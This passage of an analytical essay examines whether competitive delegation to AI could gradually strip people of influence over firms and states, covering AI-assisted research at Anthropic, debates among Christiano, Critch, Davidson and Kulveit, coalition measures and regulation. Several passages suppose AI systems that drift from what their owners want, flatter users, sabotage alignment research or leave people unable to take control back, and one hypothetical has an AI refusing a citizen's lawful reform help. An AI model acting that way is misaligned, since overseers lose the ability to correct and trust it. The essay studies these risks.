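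The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less sceptical in his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, writing that once the technology is ready and he has figured out how to make AI do a task, "that's it, it's done". Each new clerk has to be trained, but a procedure that works with a frozen model works every time, for every copy. The effort of developing the procedure is a drawback only if the task is rare.

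More recent work has weakened Patel's point about memory. Astra learned unfamiliar games using only a summary and its own reasoning, without changes to its weights or a billion tokens. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, agents with a written memory and accurate feedback succeeded far more often than agents without a written memory. Much of what a new employee learns, such as which customers are closed on Mondays, can be written down in this way.

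Who is right then depends on how much useful knowledge people can write down. A steel buyer can record that one supplier always delivers late in August, but she may be unable to explain how she knows from a supplier's voice that he is bluffing. Nelson and Winter thought such tacit knowledge made up much of a firm's routines. Patel's argument is strong for jobs that depend on it and weak for other jobs, and no one has a good estimate of how many jobs fall into each group.

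Even if he is right about whole jobs, firms can delegate parts of them. If a model takes over 30% of the work of each of ten clerks, the firm needs only seven clerks, although the model can't replace any of them individually. An objection to the idea that AI will soon replace most staff therefore has less force against premise 3, which requires only enough delegation for people to lose their influence.

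Patel sharpened his view in a December 2025 essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He noted that AI companies pay to train models specifically to use web browsers and Excel, and argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills at work, while AGI isn't near if they won't. This overlooks the possibility that frequent retraining is expensive but good enough. A firm that buys a model with Excel skills doesn't care that the developer had to pay for them.

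On his Dwarkesh Podcast site he also predicted that a company would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. The published methods for changing a model's weights while it is in use are still research proposals. Firms can buy systems that keep notes and compact their history, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, and retraining services such as Trajectory's. These products do not change the weights between updates.

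If model-level learning did arrive, its effect would depend on whether firms shared the lessons. Patel imagines one model working across the economy as accountant, programmer and researcher, with all its copies pooling what they learn. That would raise the stopping point much faster than any single firm could. It would also give what Hammer Co. had learned about buying steel to every other hammer maker using the model, so the firms would differ less and selection among them would weaken. If each firm kept its own lessons, the early delegators would have a lead that rivals could not buy, and the differences that premise 1 requires would last longer.

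Tom Reed argues in his 2026 essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* that an AI system can't become good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that only slow and expensive work in the real world supplies them. If that is right, firms that delegate work to AI also produce the material from which the next models learn, so delegation would drive learning at least as much as the reverse. Ukraine's drone footage is already training material of this kind.

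### AI that helps to build AI

A stronger version of premise 3 holds that the pressure to delegate comes from competition, not from models improving themselves. That claim is harder to defend now that AI does a good deal of the research AI companies use to produce better AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* published figures on how much of the company's AI research and development AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3 AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of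 the work was at AL3 or above, and none of what the company measured was at AL5.

Anthropic reported these figures about itself, using internal records such as Slack messages and its own models to make the ratings. If a model treated detailed requests as general instructions, it would move work from "collaborates" to "leads" even though nobody was working differently. The 26% share is also weak evidence about speed, because the tasks that AI leads may never have delayed anyone.

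Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR concluded in November, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also said that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

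METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the company's pace has doubled, then without AI it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level.

This estimate is uncertain. The main index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the reasoning. The company said the details could speed up other AI developers, which is at least some evidence that it feels competitive pressure.

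Staff estimates of their own productivity are unreliable and could be too high or too low. In informal polls, employees with access to the newest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own research on how badly people judge such effects.

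Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and did nothing for the other 45%, the whole would take 0.55/12 + 0.45 of the original time, or about half.

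People still choose what to work on, but their lead over models in making that choice has narrowed. gentic.news summarises a test from *When AI builds itself* in which a model and a human researcher each chose the next step in a research session. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test covered single steps, so it is weaker evidence of how well models judge which projects deserve a year of work.

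METR's interviewees said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reads the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Mowshowitz draws a more alarming conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He says that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), the point at which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. A forecast that assumes there are none could therefore easily be wrong.

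A frozen version of Claude helps staff build the next version, but no Claude model changes its own weights at work. This still affects Hammer Co., because when Anthropic delegates more of its research to Claude, new models arrive faster and the stopping point rises for every firm that licenses them. In the earlier table, doubling that rise takes the slower firm from 45% to 62% in five years. Competition among AI developers is one cause of better models, and better models sharpen competition among the developers' customers, so the pressure doesn't come from competition alone.

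### How much of premise 3 survives

Premise 3 as worded excludes only model-level learning, and read that way it is probably true. The drone guidance in Ukraine, the trading programs in London and the programming agents at the company that He and colleagues studied all gave somebody a reason to delegate more, although none of the models learned while in use. Written memory can supply much of what on-the-job learning would, and retraining supplies more. Updating a model's weights on the job would speed up the process, perhaps greatly if copies pooled their lessons, but the process doesn't depend on it.

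The claim that better models are unnecessary is much harder to defend. If models never improved, there would be a limit to how much firms delegated to them, and firms could raise it only by simplifying their work, automating alongside their trading partners or letting their own staff's skills decay. Those changes might raise the share of decisions delegated to AI from 30% to 50%, but it is doubtful that they could raise it to 90%. The most dangerous scenario, in which AI makes nearly all decisions, therefore depends on retraining, though not on models that learn on the job.

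Nobody knows how far organisations can extend their use of the models in service in late 2026 before they need newer ones. The programmers in the study by He and colleagues got steadily more out of AI over nine months, but newer models came out in that time, so their gains may reflect practice, better models or both. Firms that keep an old model after its successor appears would be better evidence. If they go on widening its permissions year after year, frozen models can take on much more than they do now, but if they stop until they upgrade, further widening depends on retraining.

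## Whether delegation costs humans their influence

Delegation alone doesn't establish premise 4's prediction that people will have less and less influence over firms that keep widening their models' permissions. An investor who hires a fund manager gives up hundreds of decisions a year, but she can still read the results, replace him and spend the proceeds. Hammer Co.'s owner might be in the same position after handing her steel buying to a model, if the model does what she wants.

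### What an obedient firm does with its money

Paul Christiano made this objection in 2021, in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He accepted that competition would push every company in the production web to automate, produce and save a great deal, but argued that somebody still decides how to use what a company earns. He asked at what point an AI system aligned with a company's shareholders would use the company's resources against them. An aligned AI chief executive would tell the board that things were going wrong. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories.

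Critch answered that boards would give up control one step at a time. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to meet less often, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept their meetings, but a company that kept them alone would be at a disadvantage. The boards also fail to agree to keep them, and competition law might forbid such an agreement anyway.

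Critch regards alignment as a matter of degree, and he pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. Similarly, if each of 100 changes to a company preserved 99% of what its board wanted, only 37% would be left. This calculation assumes that nobody repairs a loss, but a board that noticed a bad year would probably reverse some of the changes.

Christiano replied that a system which keeps the board content with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misaligned AI. The two were partly arguing about what "misaligned" means. Another commenter suggested that they also disagreed about how much work a check-in takes. If a few people can do it in a couple of days, the system is nearly sound and the company skips the check only because its rivals do, so easing the competition would help. If a check-in takes much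 of the effort that went into training the system, developers need to build a better system.

They also disagreed about how strong the pressure would be. Christiano estimated that if people on average saved 99% of their income and one person saved only 95%, her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, her share falls only to 69% of what it was (10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1)), and that would take about 310 years at 3% growth a year. Owners can therefore spend a good deal on human purposes without losing much of their share of wealth.

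This calculation covers only what owners consume. Critch was worried about the losses from supervision, which could be far larger when rivals decide in seconds. He added that people who wanted influence for good ends would find it easiest to copy, or invest in, organisations that cared only about growth. Christiano asked why those organisations would be ahead. Critch suggested that they would cooperate well because they shared a simple goal, but Christiano objected that a firm which shared its discoveries freely with competitors would lose to one that sold them. Critch had no good answer. His argument about supervision is stronger because it doesn't depend on firms cooperating.

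A third commenter answered Christiano's question more directly, arguing that a company can raise its share price in ways that harm its shareholders. Suppose a woman owns $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1 billion. The company earns an extra $1 million by polluting the river in her town, which costs each of the 100,000 residents $50. Her part of the extra profit is $10, so she ends up $40 worse off. Companies already do this without AI, but a system instructed to maximise profit might find many more such opportunities.

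### Living on capital instead of wages

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, raised similar objections to Kulveit and colleagues' argument in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. He accepts that everyone could in principle lose influence even if developers solved alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

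His economic argument is that people would lose their wages but still own the companies, land and machines, and could have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners, who are people. If they earn wages, developers can add more systems so cheaply that competition would push wages down toward the cost of computing, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could tax whatever is left at more than 50%.

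Suppose an economy pays 60 of its 100 units in wages and 40 to owners. If machines replace every worker, the owners' share rises from 40% to 100%. People as a group still receive all the income, but a family that lived on wages loses its income. Davidson accepts this and expects automation to concentrate wealth heavily.

Jan Kulveit replied that people would find it hard to pick investments that keep up with an economy in upheaval. They would also depend more on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. Davidson asked why that dependence would grow, since property already relies on enforcement. David Duvenaud, Kulveit's co-author, answered that theft does limited damage to someone who can still earn a wage. A worker can rebuild $50,000 of lost savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to live on.

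Duvenaud also pointed out that, when he wrote, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. Another commenter objected that the law would shut out most AI systems too, so the restriction would favour the people who were allowed to invest. Duvenaud answered that AI systems inside a successful company could multiply quickly and build on their advantage. The commenter still didn't see why these systems would outpace people who had the same access and AI to help them. On this point the evidence supports Davidson's prediction that a few people would gain at the expense of the rest.

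Taxing AI income could also be harder than Davidson suggests, because AI systems can blur the line between spending on themselves and investing in the business. Suppose an AI-run company earns 100 units and spends 95 on computing. If the law counts all 95 as a business expense, a 50% tax on profit raises 2.5 units. If half the computing served only the AI system's own purposes, and the company couldn't deduct that half, the tax would raise about 26. Davidson accepted that this could tilt an economy toward what AI systems want, even if nobody paid them wages.

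Money gives people influence only if they use it for ends of their own. Davidson thinks people would keep control of culture because they would be its paying customers, and because others would see that people exploited by AI-made entertainment did badly, and would not copy them. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what customers want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts that influence some of the world's richest people, even though the people who run them have almost no money. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. Duvenaud answered that people already own companies that make clickbait, and those companies compete to make it as effective as they can.

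### Who the government's AI would serve

Davidson finds it harder still to see how the people at the top, such as the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies, could lose their influence. There are few of them, they could ask truthful AI systems what was about to happen, and they would have every reason to stop it.

Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how states and large companies work. He expects their AI systems to serve the institution rather than its nominal head, who often serves the institution more than they control it. For example, Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a great deal of say over customs duties and could spend the money, but the king today has almost no such power.

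Davidson also asks whether handing over decisions would be bad. He thinks that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to a wiser, better-motivated aligned AI could be a grave mistake. If such a system drafted better laws than politicians do, voters would be more likely to get what they wanted. Kulveit asks whom such a system would be aligned with. If the US government's AI systems served the state in general, people would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems obeyed the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist.

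Davidson asked in return why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the AI's goals. He also asked why a system that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's two cases leave out a third, in which different AI systems serve parliament, the courts, ministries and opposition parties, much as human officials do now. That arrangement would preserve some checks on power, but only while people could still direct their own part of it.

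One commenter disputed the comparison with kings, arguing that kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the others. On this view, the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in the rest, which is closer to the familiar story of AI takeover than to a gradual loss of influence.

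The same commenter thought ideas had also played a part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and aristocrats who read them sometimes came to agree that the people deserved more power. AI-written culture might persuade people to give up power in the same way. But the French court put up with Voltaire because few writers who flattered it were as witty, whereas AI could supply any side with good writers. If people who wanted to keep human control funded only 1% of the AI systems producing culture, the work of those systems might still be as good as that of the other 99%.

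Another commenter added that medieval kings never held as much power as they claimed. They depended on their nobles, who put up with them because the crown settled disputes without much bloodshed. Once kings gathered real power of their own, the nobles no longer had that reason to put up with them.

The history of the British monarchy supports Kulveit's claim that an office can keep its titles after losing its power. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, although the formal right remains. But the power went to Parliament, which consists of people, after open conflicts, so this history is weak evidence that power could pass from all people to institutions without anyone noticing.

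### Strength now, control later

David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, gave a different explanation of how leaders could lose control. They might foresee the loss and accept it, because handing more decisions to AI makes them stronger now and costs them control only later. In Krueger's example, a leader decides, "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", and lets an AI system take over his domain afterwards. The more leaders accept such deals, the harder it is for the others to refuse, since a leader who loses power this year won't have it in a hundred years. Leaders might also fail to agree on restraint because they can't decide how to divide the gains from it.

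Davidson replied that this leader must have handed over to misaligned AI, because an aligned system would keep representing his interests. Krueger didn't accept this, saying his story was about people who put their short-term interests first. But his main worry was that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI, so that even if developers knew how to align a system, competition would prevent anyone from using the method.

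Davidson accepted that firms could face this kind of pressure. He suggested calling it "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI", which he thought described the danger better than the paper's account of economic, cultural and political losses that reinforce one another. His description is narrower than premise 4. It implies that people lose influence by delegating when the AI is misaligned, and that competition makes them delegate anyway. If safe systems became as cheap and capable as unsafe ones, the danger he describes would mostly disappear.

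Davidson also doubts that moderately misaligned AI would last. If AI systems were aligned enough to do honest research on alignment, millions of them working for years could fix the remaining faults. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the research, the danger would be deliberate power-seeking. Gradual disempowerment requires something in between, and Davidson describes a scenario in which some 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that flatter their users. People adopt beliefs that justify using the systems, and those who want honest ones are too few to change anything. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it less likely than the other dangers.

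Zvi Mowshowitz thinks delegation costs people influence even when the AI follows every instruction. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he writes that Kulveit and colleagues left out the assumption that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own because that is more efficient. He accuses Tyler Cowen of assuming that people control any AI they own. Mowshowitz is right that people can own something without controlling it, as shareholders who never vote do. But he expects owners to give up control because those who don't will lose to those who do, which is premise 2. Klarna's customer service showed that this premise holds for some decisions and fails for others.

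### Asking the AI for advice

A commenter on the post announcing the paper thought that advice alone would prevent the worst outcome. Before changing how a company or government worked, its leaders could ask an aligned AI system what would happen. If it predicted that people would lose all their power, they would do something else. This wouldn't require rivals to cooperate, because shareholders and officials would vote to keep their own power.

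Kulveit answered that leaders pursue their own interests and try not to harm citizens or shareholders too badly, but also serve the needs of their institution, often without realising it. He imagined an AI system telling a citizen that her country was on course for gradual disempowerment and needed massive reform. The system would then refuse to help her destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government overseers were monitoring the system, and would offer her mental health advice instead.

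This reply is weaker than it sounds, since most reforms of government are legal. An AI system could help someone write to their representative, organise a campaign or stand for election. Kulveit's point is strongest where the people who benefit from an arrangement also decide which changes to it are legal. A warning also doesn't help someone who can't act on it. Hammer Co.'s clerk may learn from a chatbot that the firm is about to replace her, but only the owner can prevent that.

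Krueger thought that asking AI for advice was already too slow, because if AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks while people consider the advice will lose. He described two teams of people and AI in which the stronger team at the end of each week survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, but only if its people are certain to stay in charge. Krueger predicted that Team A would win and that its people would no longer be in control.

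The commenter replied that B's AI could seek power just as hard as A's while people still decide in the end how to use what it gains, without approving each step. Even if aligning its AI sets B back, this may happen only once. He supposed that B starts somewhere between three months behind A and three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and spends one month on alignment work that succeeds half the time. B then wins if it started more than a month ahead and the work succeeds, a probability of 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six. Without the delay, its chance would have been one in two.

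A small loss of power from keeping people in charge matters much more if it recurs. If keeping people in charge reduces B's power relative to A by 1% once, B ends the year with 99% of its original relative power. If the same loss happens every week, B ends the year with 59%. Having people approve each steel contract causes a recurring loss, while setting an AI's goals properly might not. People could therefore lose their say over daily operations long before they lose their say over what the profits are for.

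The rule that only the stronger team survives also exaggerates the pressure on most firms, because less productive firms can stay in business for years. The rule describes a trading race more accurately than it describes the market for hammers.

Good advice would prevent some losses better than others. Davidson thought AI advisers were more likely to give enough warning of human extinction than of a future much worse than it could have been. One of his critics asked why political leaders regularly listen to bad advisers now. Another commenter, writing about Critch's imagined flash war, suggested that leaders might trust an AI system's military judgement because it had done well at other things, even if it was bad at war, and that it could then give them bad advice without any deception.

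### Counting who can win a vote

Most of these arguments use words like control but include no way to measure it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a measure for group decisions, based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups choose. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else does, and minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

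Suppose a five-member committee at Hammer Co. approves large contracts by majority vote, with one vote each. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as the firm replaces people with AI systems.

| AI members | Coalitions of three people | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of three AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
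| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When two of the five members are AI systems, they need a person's vote to form a majority, while the three people can still outvote them if they agree. When three are AI systems, they can form a majority without any human votes, and the two remaining people cannot form one by themselves. Someone who counts only the remaining people would miss that the third replacement, unlike the second, moves the majority from people to AI systems.

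People can lose influence before that threshold. If the two AI members run on the same model, they may always vote alike. When they do, and each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the AI systems lose only if all three people vote against them, so they win 87.5% of the time. Two people who always voted together would win just as often, but copies of one model are more likely to agree on every question than two colleagues are.

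Removing people from the committee also reduces how many must agree on a decision, even if no AI members are added. If Hammer Co. cuts the committee from five people to three because AI has taken over the preparatory work, two people can settle a question that used to take three.

The AI can also decide the outcome without voting, by setting the agenda. Suppose a committee of five people must choose one of three steel suppliers, A, B or C. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and the fifth ranks them C, A, B. The committee votes on two suppliers first, then on the winner and the remaining supplier. A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two, so the supplier left out of the first vote always wins the second. If the AI sets the order of the votes, it can therefore choose the supplier, even though only people vote and all of them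 vote honestly.

Counting coalitions alone would not reveal this, because the committee's members and voting rule stay the same. Somebody would also have to record who chose the options and their order. That is harder to measure, because nobody sees the options that AI left out.

Moon and Boudreaux describe a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Three AI systems that ran everything would meet that definition, and so would three people. The end state therefore includes the concentration of power that Davidson expects, and the two outcomes differ only in who belongs to the coalition. Most companies don't vote on most decisions. If Hammer Co.'s model can sign steel contracts worth up to $50,000 by itself, it is a decisive coalition of one for those contracts, while a larger contract may still need the owner's signature. Counting coalitions for each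 kind of decision, and weighting them by money, would measure influence better than the share of all decisions that AI makes.

### Whether people could take decisions back

An AI majority on a committee matters less if the owner can dissolve the committee at any time. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people must be able to set important aims, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates to keep their influence, but they don't need to supervise every action. The analysis separates how much influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will lose it permanently.

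Suppose two hammer makers each let AI make 80% of their decisions. One still employs two experienced steel buyers and could replace its model within a month. The other has no buyers, keeps its records in a format only the model's supplier can read, and would need three years to train new staff. The two firms delegate equally, but only the second has lost much of its influence over its own buying. Davidson's argument that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond holds for the first firm but not for the second, which loses the ability to respond while it waits.

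In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview that RAND published in June 2026, Boudreaux gives reasons why the loss of human influence might become permanent. If AI systems were in control, they would have to choose to return power. People might have lost the skills to use it. Removing AI from thousands of connected decisions would also be slow and expensive. Only the first reason requires anything like a takeover, since the other two could apply in an ordinary firm whose model does exactly what it is told.

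An AI system that correctly works out what a person wants and gives her good advice each time can still leave her with fewer options later. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulates people who choose among actions while an AI system suggests the best one and nudges them toward it. The simulated people could lose many of their options over time, even though the AI pursued what they wanted. When the system was also penalized for reducing future options, people kept them. The simulations assumed the nudge, so they don't show how strongly real assistants influence people.

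Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. Hammer Co. could switch off its buying model for a week each year and see whether its staff could still order steel. To pass, it might have to keep two buyers at a total cost of $180,000 a year. If its sales are $10 million, it would have to raise prices by 1.8% to cover that cost or accept a lower profit. Keeping the buyers would let the firm order steel if the model fails and bargain harder with the model's supplier. Society would also benefit because people could still change what firms do, but Hammer Co. would earn nothing from most of that benefit. A rival that gets rid of its buyers can sell hammers more cheaply until its model fails.

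## Whether rules and agreements can change what competition rewards

A rival can undercut Hammer Co. by getting rid of its own steel buyers only because nothing prevents it from doing so. If a law made every hammer maker keep two buyers, each would pay the same $180,000 a year, and none would lose orders to the others because of that cost. Under premise 5, nobody makes such a change before people have lost the influence they would need to make it.

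### How a rule enters the arithmetic

In the replicator equation, the speed and direction of selection depend on the gap in growth between heavy and light delegators, which was five percentage points in the hammer market. To illustrate, suppose the gap exists because a heavy delegator with sales of $10 million spends $500,000 a year less than a light one, and every $100,000 it saves adds one point to its growth. A rule narrows the gap by taking some of those savings away.

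| Rule | Yearly cost to a heavy delegator | Remaining gap in growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5 points |
| 40% tax on the savings | $200,000 | 3 points |
| Liability for $300,000 of damage that unchecked decisions do to others | $300,000 | 2 points |
| Licence fee for heavy use of AI | $400,000 | 1 point |
| Human sign-off on every decision, which takes ten staff at $80,000 | $800,000 | −3 points |

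Under the sign-off rule, heavy delegators shrink by 1% a year while light delegators grow by 2%, so competition now favors light delegators. The shift is again slow, and heavy delegators that start with half the market would take about 74 years to fall to a tenth of it. Managers would react much sooner, because a firm that pays for both a model and the people who check it has an obvious reason to drop one of them.

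A tax on the savings from delegation can't reverse a heavy delegator's advantage, since even a 90% rate leaves it half a percentage point ahead. A fixed charge for each delegated decision could reverse it if the charge exceeds what the decision saves. A flat licence fee weighs most on small firms. A $400,000 fee takes only 0.4 points from a heavy delegator with sales of $100 million, so it would mainly protect large firms from small ones.

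Rules also change how much each firm delegates. In the earlier example, the weekly gain from delegating one more percentage point of decisions started at $900 and fell by $30 with each point, so delegation stopped at 30%. A charge of $300 a week per point would stop it at 20%. But a better model that added $300 to the gain at every point would move it back to 30%, so a government would have to raise the charge as fast as models improved to hold delegation at 20%.

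A rule meant to reverse automation has to be harsher if it comes late. A hammer maker that delegates its buying saves more time as more of its suppliers automate, and delegating is worthwhile only if it saves at least six hours a contract. When 30% of suppliers are automated, it saves 6.9 hours, so a rule that cuts the saving by one hour is enough to make the firm stop delegating. At 90%, it saves 20.7 hours, and the rule would have to cut the saving by about 15.

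### Checking, and places to escape to

A rule affects growth only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. If Hammer Co. saves $500,000 a year by ignoring a rule and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $5 million. That is half the firm's sales, and a firm that can't pay will go bankrupt owing most of it. If inspectors caught half of offenders each year, a fine of just over $1 million would be enough.

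Liability doesn't require inspectors, but victims must know that an AI decision harmed them and be able to prove it. Job applicants whom a model wrongly rejects seldom find out. If victims recover only a third of the $300,000 in the table, the gap is four points instead of two. Liability also doesn't cover the most important harm here, society's gradual loss of influence over its firms, because courts don't award damages for it.

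Firms can easily fake human sign-off. A manager who approves 400 quotes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, whereas Hammer Co.'s manager used to take ten minutes. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by machines alone. The German credit agency Schufa argued that this rule didn't cover its automated scores, because banks made the final decision. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a score itself counts as such a decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Somebody still has to establish in each case how heavily the bank relied on the score.

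Even a rule that inspectors can check may fail if firms can leave. Hammer Co. can't easily move its forge, but the model that buys its steel can run in any country. If obeying the rule costs $400,000 a year and moving the buying office costs $600,000 once, moving pays for itself in 18 months. A country with many customers can reduce this problem by applying the rule to every firm that sells there, wherever the firm makes its decisions, but it would then need to inspect offices abroad.

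The international minimum tax is a partial model for changing what competition rewards. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. If a company books its profits where tax is lower, other countries may collect the difference, so the company gains little by moving. The design works even if some countries don't take part, but it depends on the strongest states. In June 2025, after the United States threatened to retaliate, the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main international provisions.

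### How firms and states could undo the rules

In the version of the production web where banks automate, governments struggle to keep track of the companies, and countries with looser rules attract the business. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch adds that people eventually ask officials to shut the web down, but the officials find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The story shows how weak oversight and competition between countries could together make a rule fail, but the survival of high-tax countries suggests that rivalry over investment is weaker than Critch assumes.

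Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to oppose the rules directly, by using their gains from AI to influence policy and public opinion. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades trying to influence both. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such campaigns often win. Suppose a rule on delegation would cost ten companies $200 million a year each, and would be worth $30 a year to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $2 billion, but the companies would still be more likely to get their way, because each would lose enough to hire lobbyists, while few people would even write a letter for $30.

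Firms that delegate little have a concentrated interest in passing a rule, since it would protect them from rivals that delegate more. In the hammer market, these firms make 90% of sales at the start. As heavy delegators take over, either by growing or by being copied, the business lobby for a rule shrinks. This is another reason a rule is easier to pass early, although the harm it would prevent is then harder to see.

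Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI systems may own or trade. They also propose progressive taxes on AI revenue to support people's incomes and subsidise human work in important sectors. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule forbids, the more firms gain by getting round it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind.

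Redistribution that restores people's purchasing power could still weaken their political power. If the state collects the wealth that AI produces and hands it out, people depend on the state for their income, but the state no longer depends on them for taxes. This could leave them in much the same position as Qatar's citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at the speed of other AI systems. Both would make human influence easier to keep. A reliable delegate would remove the recurring delay that made Krueger expect the team with people in charge to lose. But it would have to be aligned with the person it represents, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment as a whole.

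*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that hand decisions to AI while visible crises distract them. Without safeguards, people in the simulation lost the ability to take decisions back within 15 to 20 years. With procedures for contesting AI decisions and guaranteed attention for the most serious problems, this took 25 to 35 years. The simulation is weak evidence that safeguards must fail, because its equations assume that reliance on AI steadily erodes human ability and were not fitted to any real government. A delay of ten years or more could be valuable if people used it to pass stronger rules.

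### A race to build the first powerful AI

How tempting it is to cut corners depends on who is competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

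A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

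s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams each choose s = 0.4, which makes a disaster 60% likely. The table gives the probability of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
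| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

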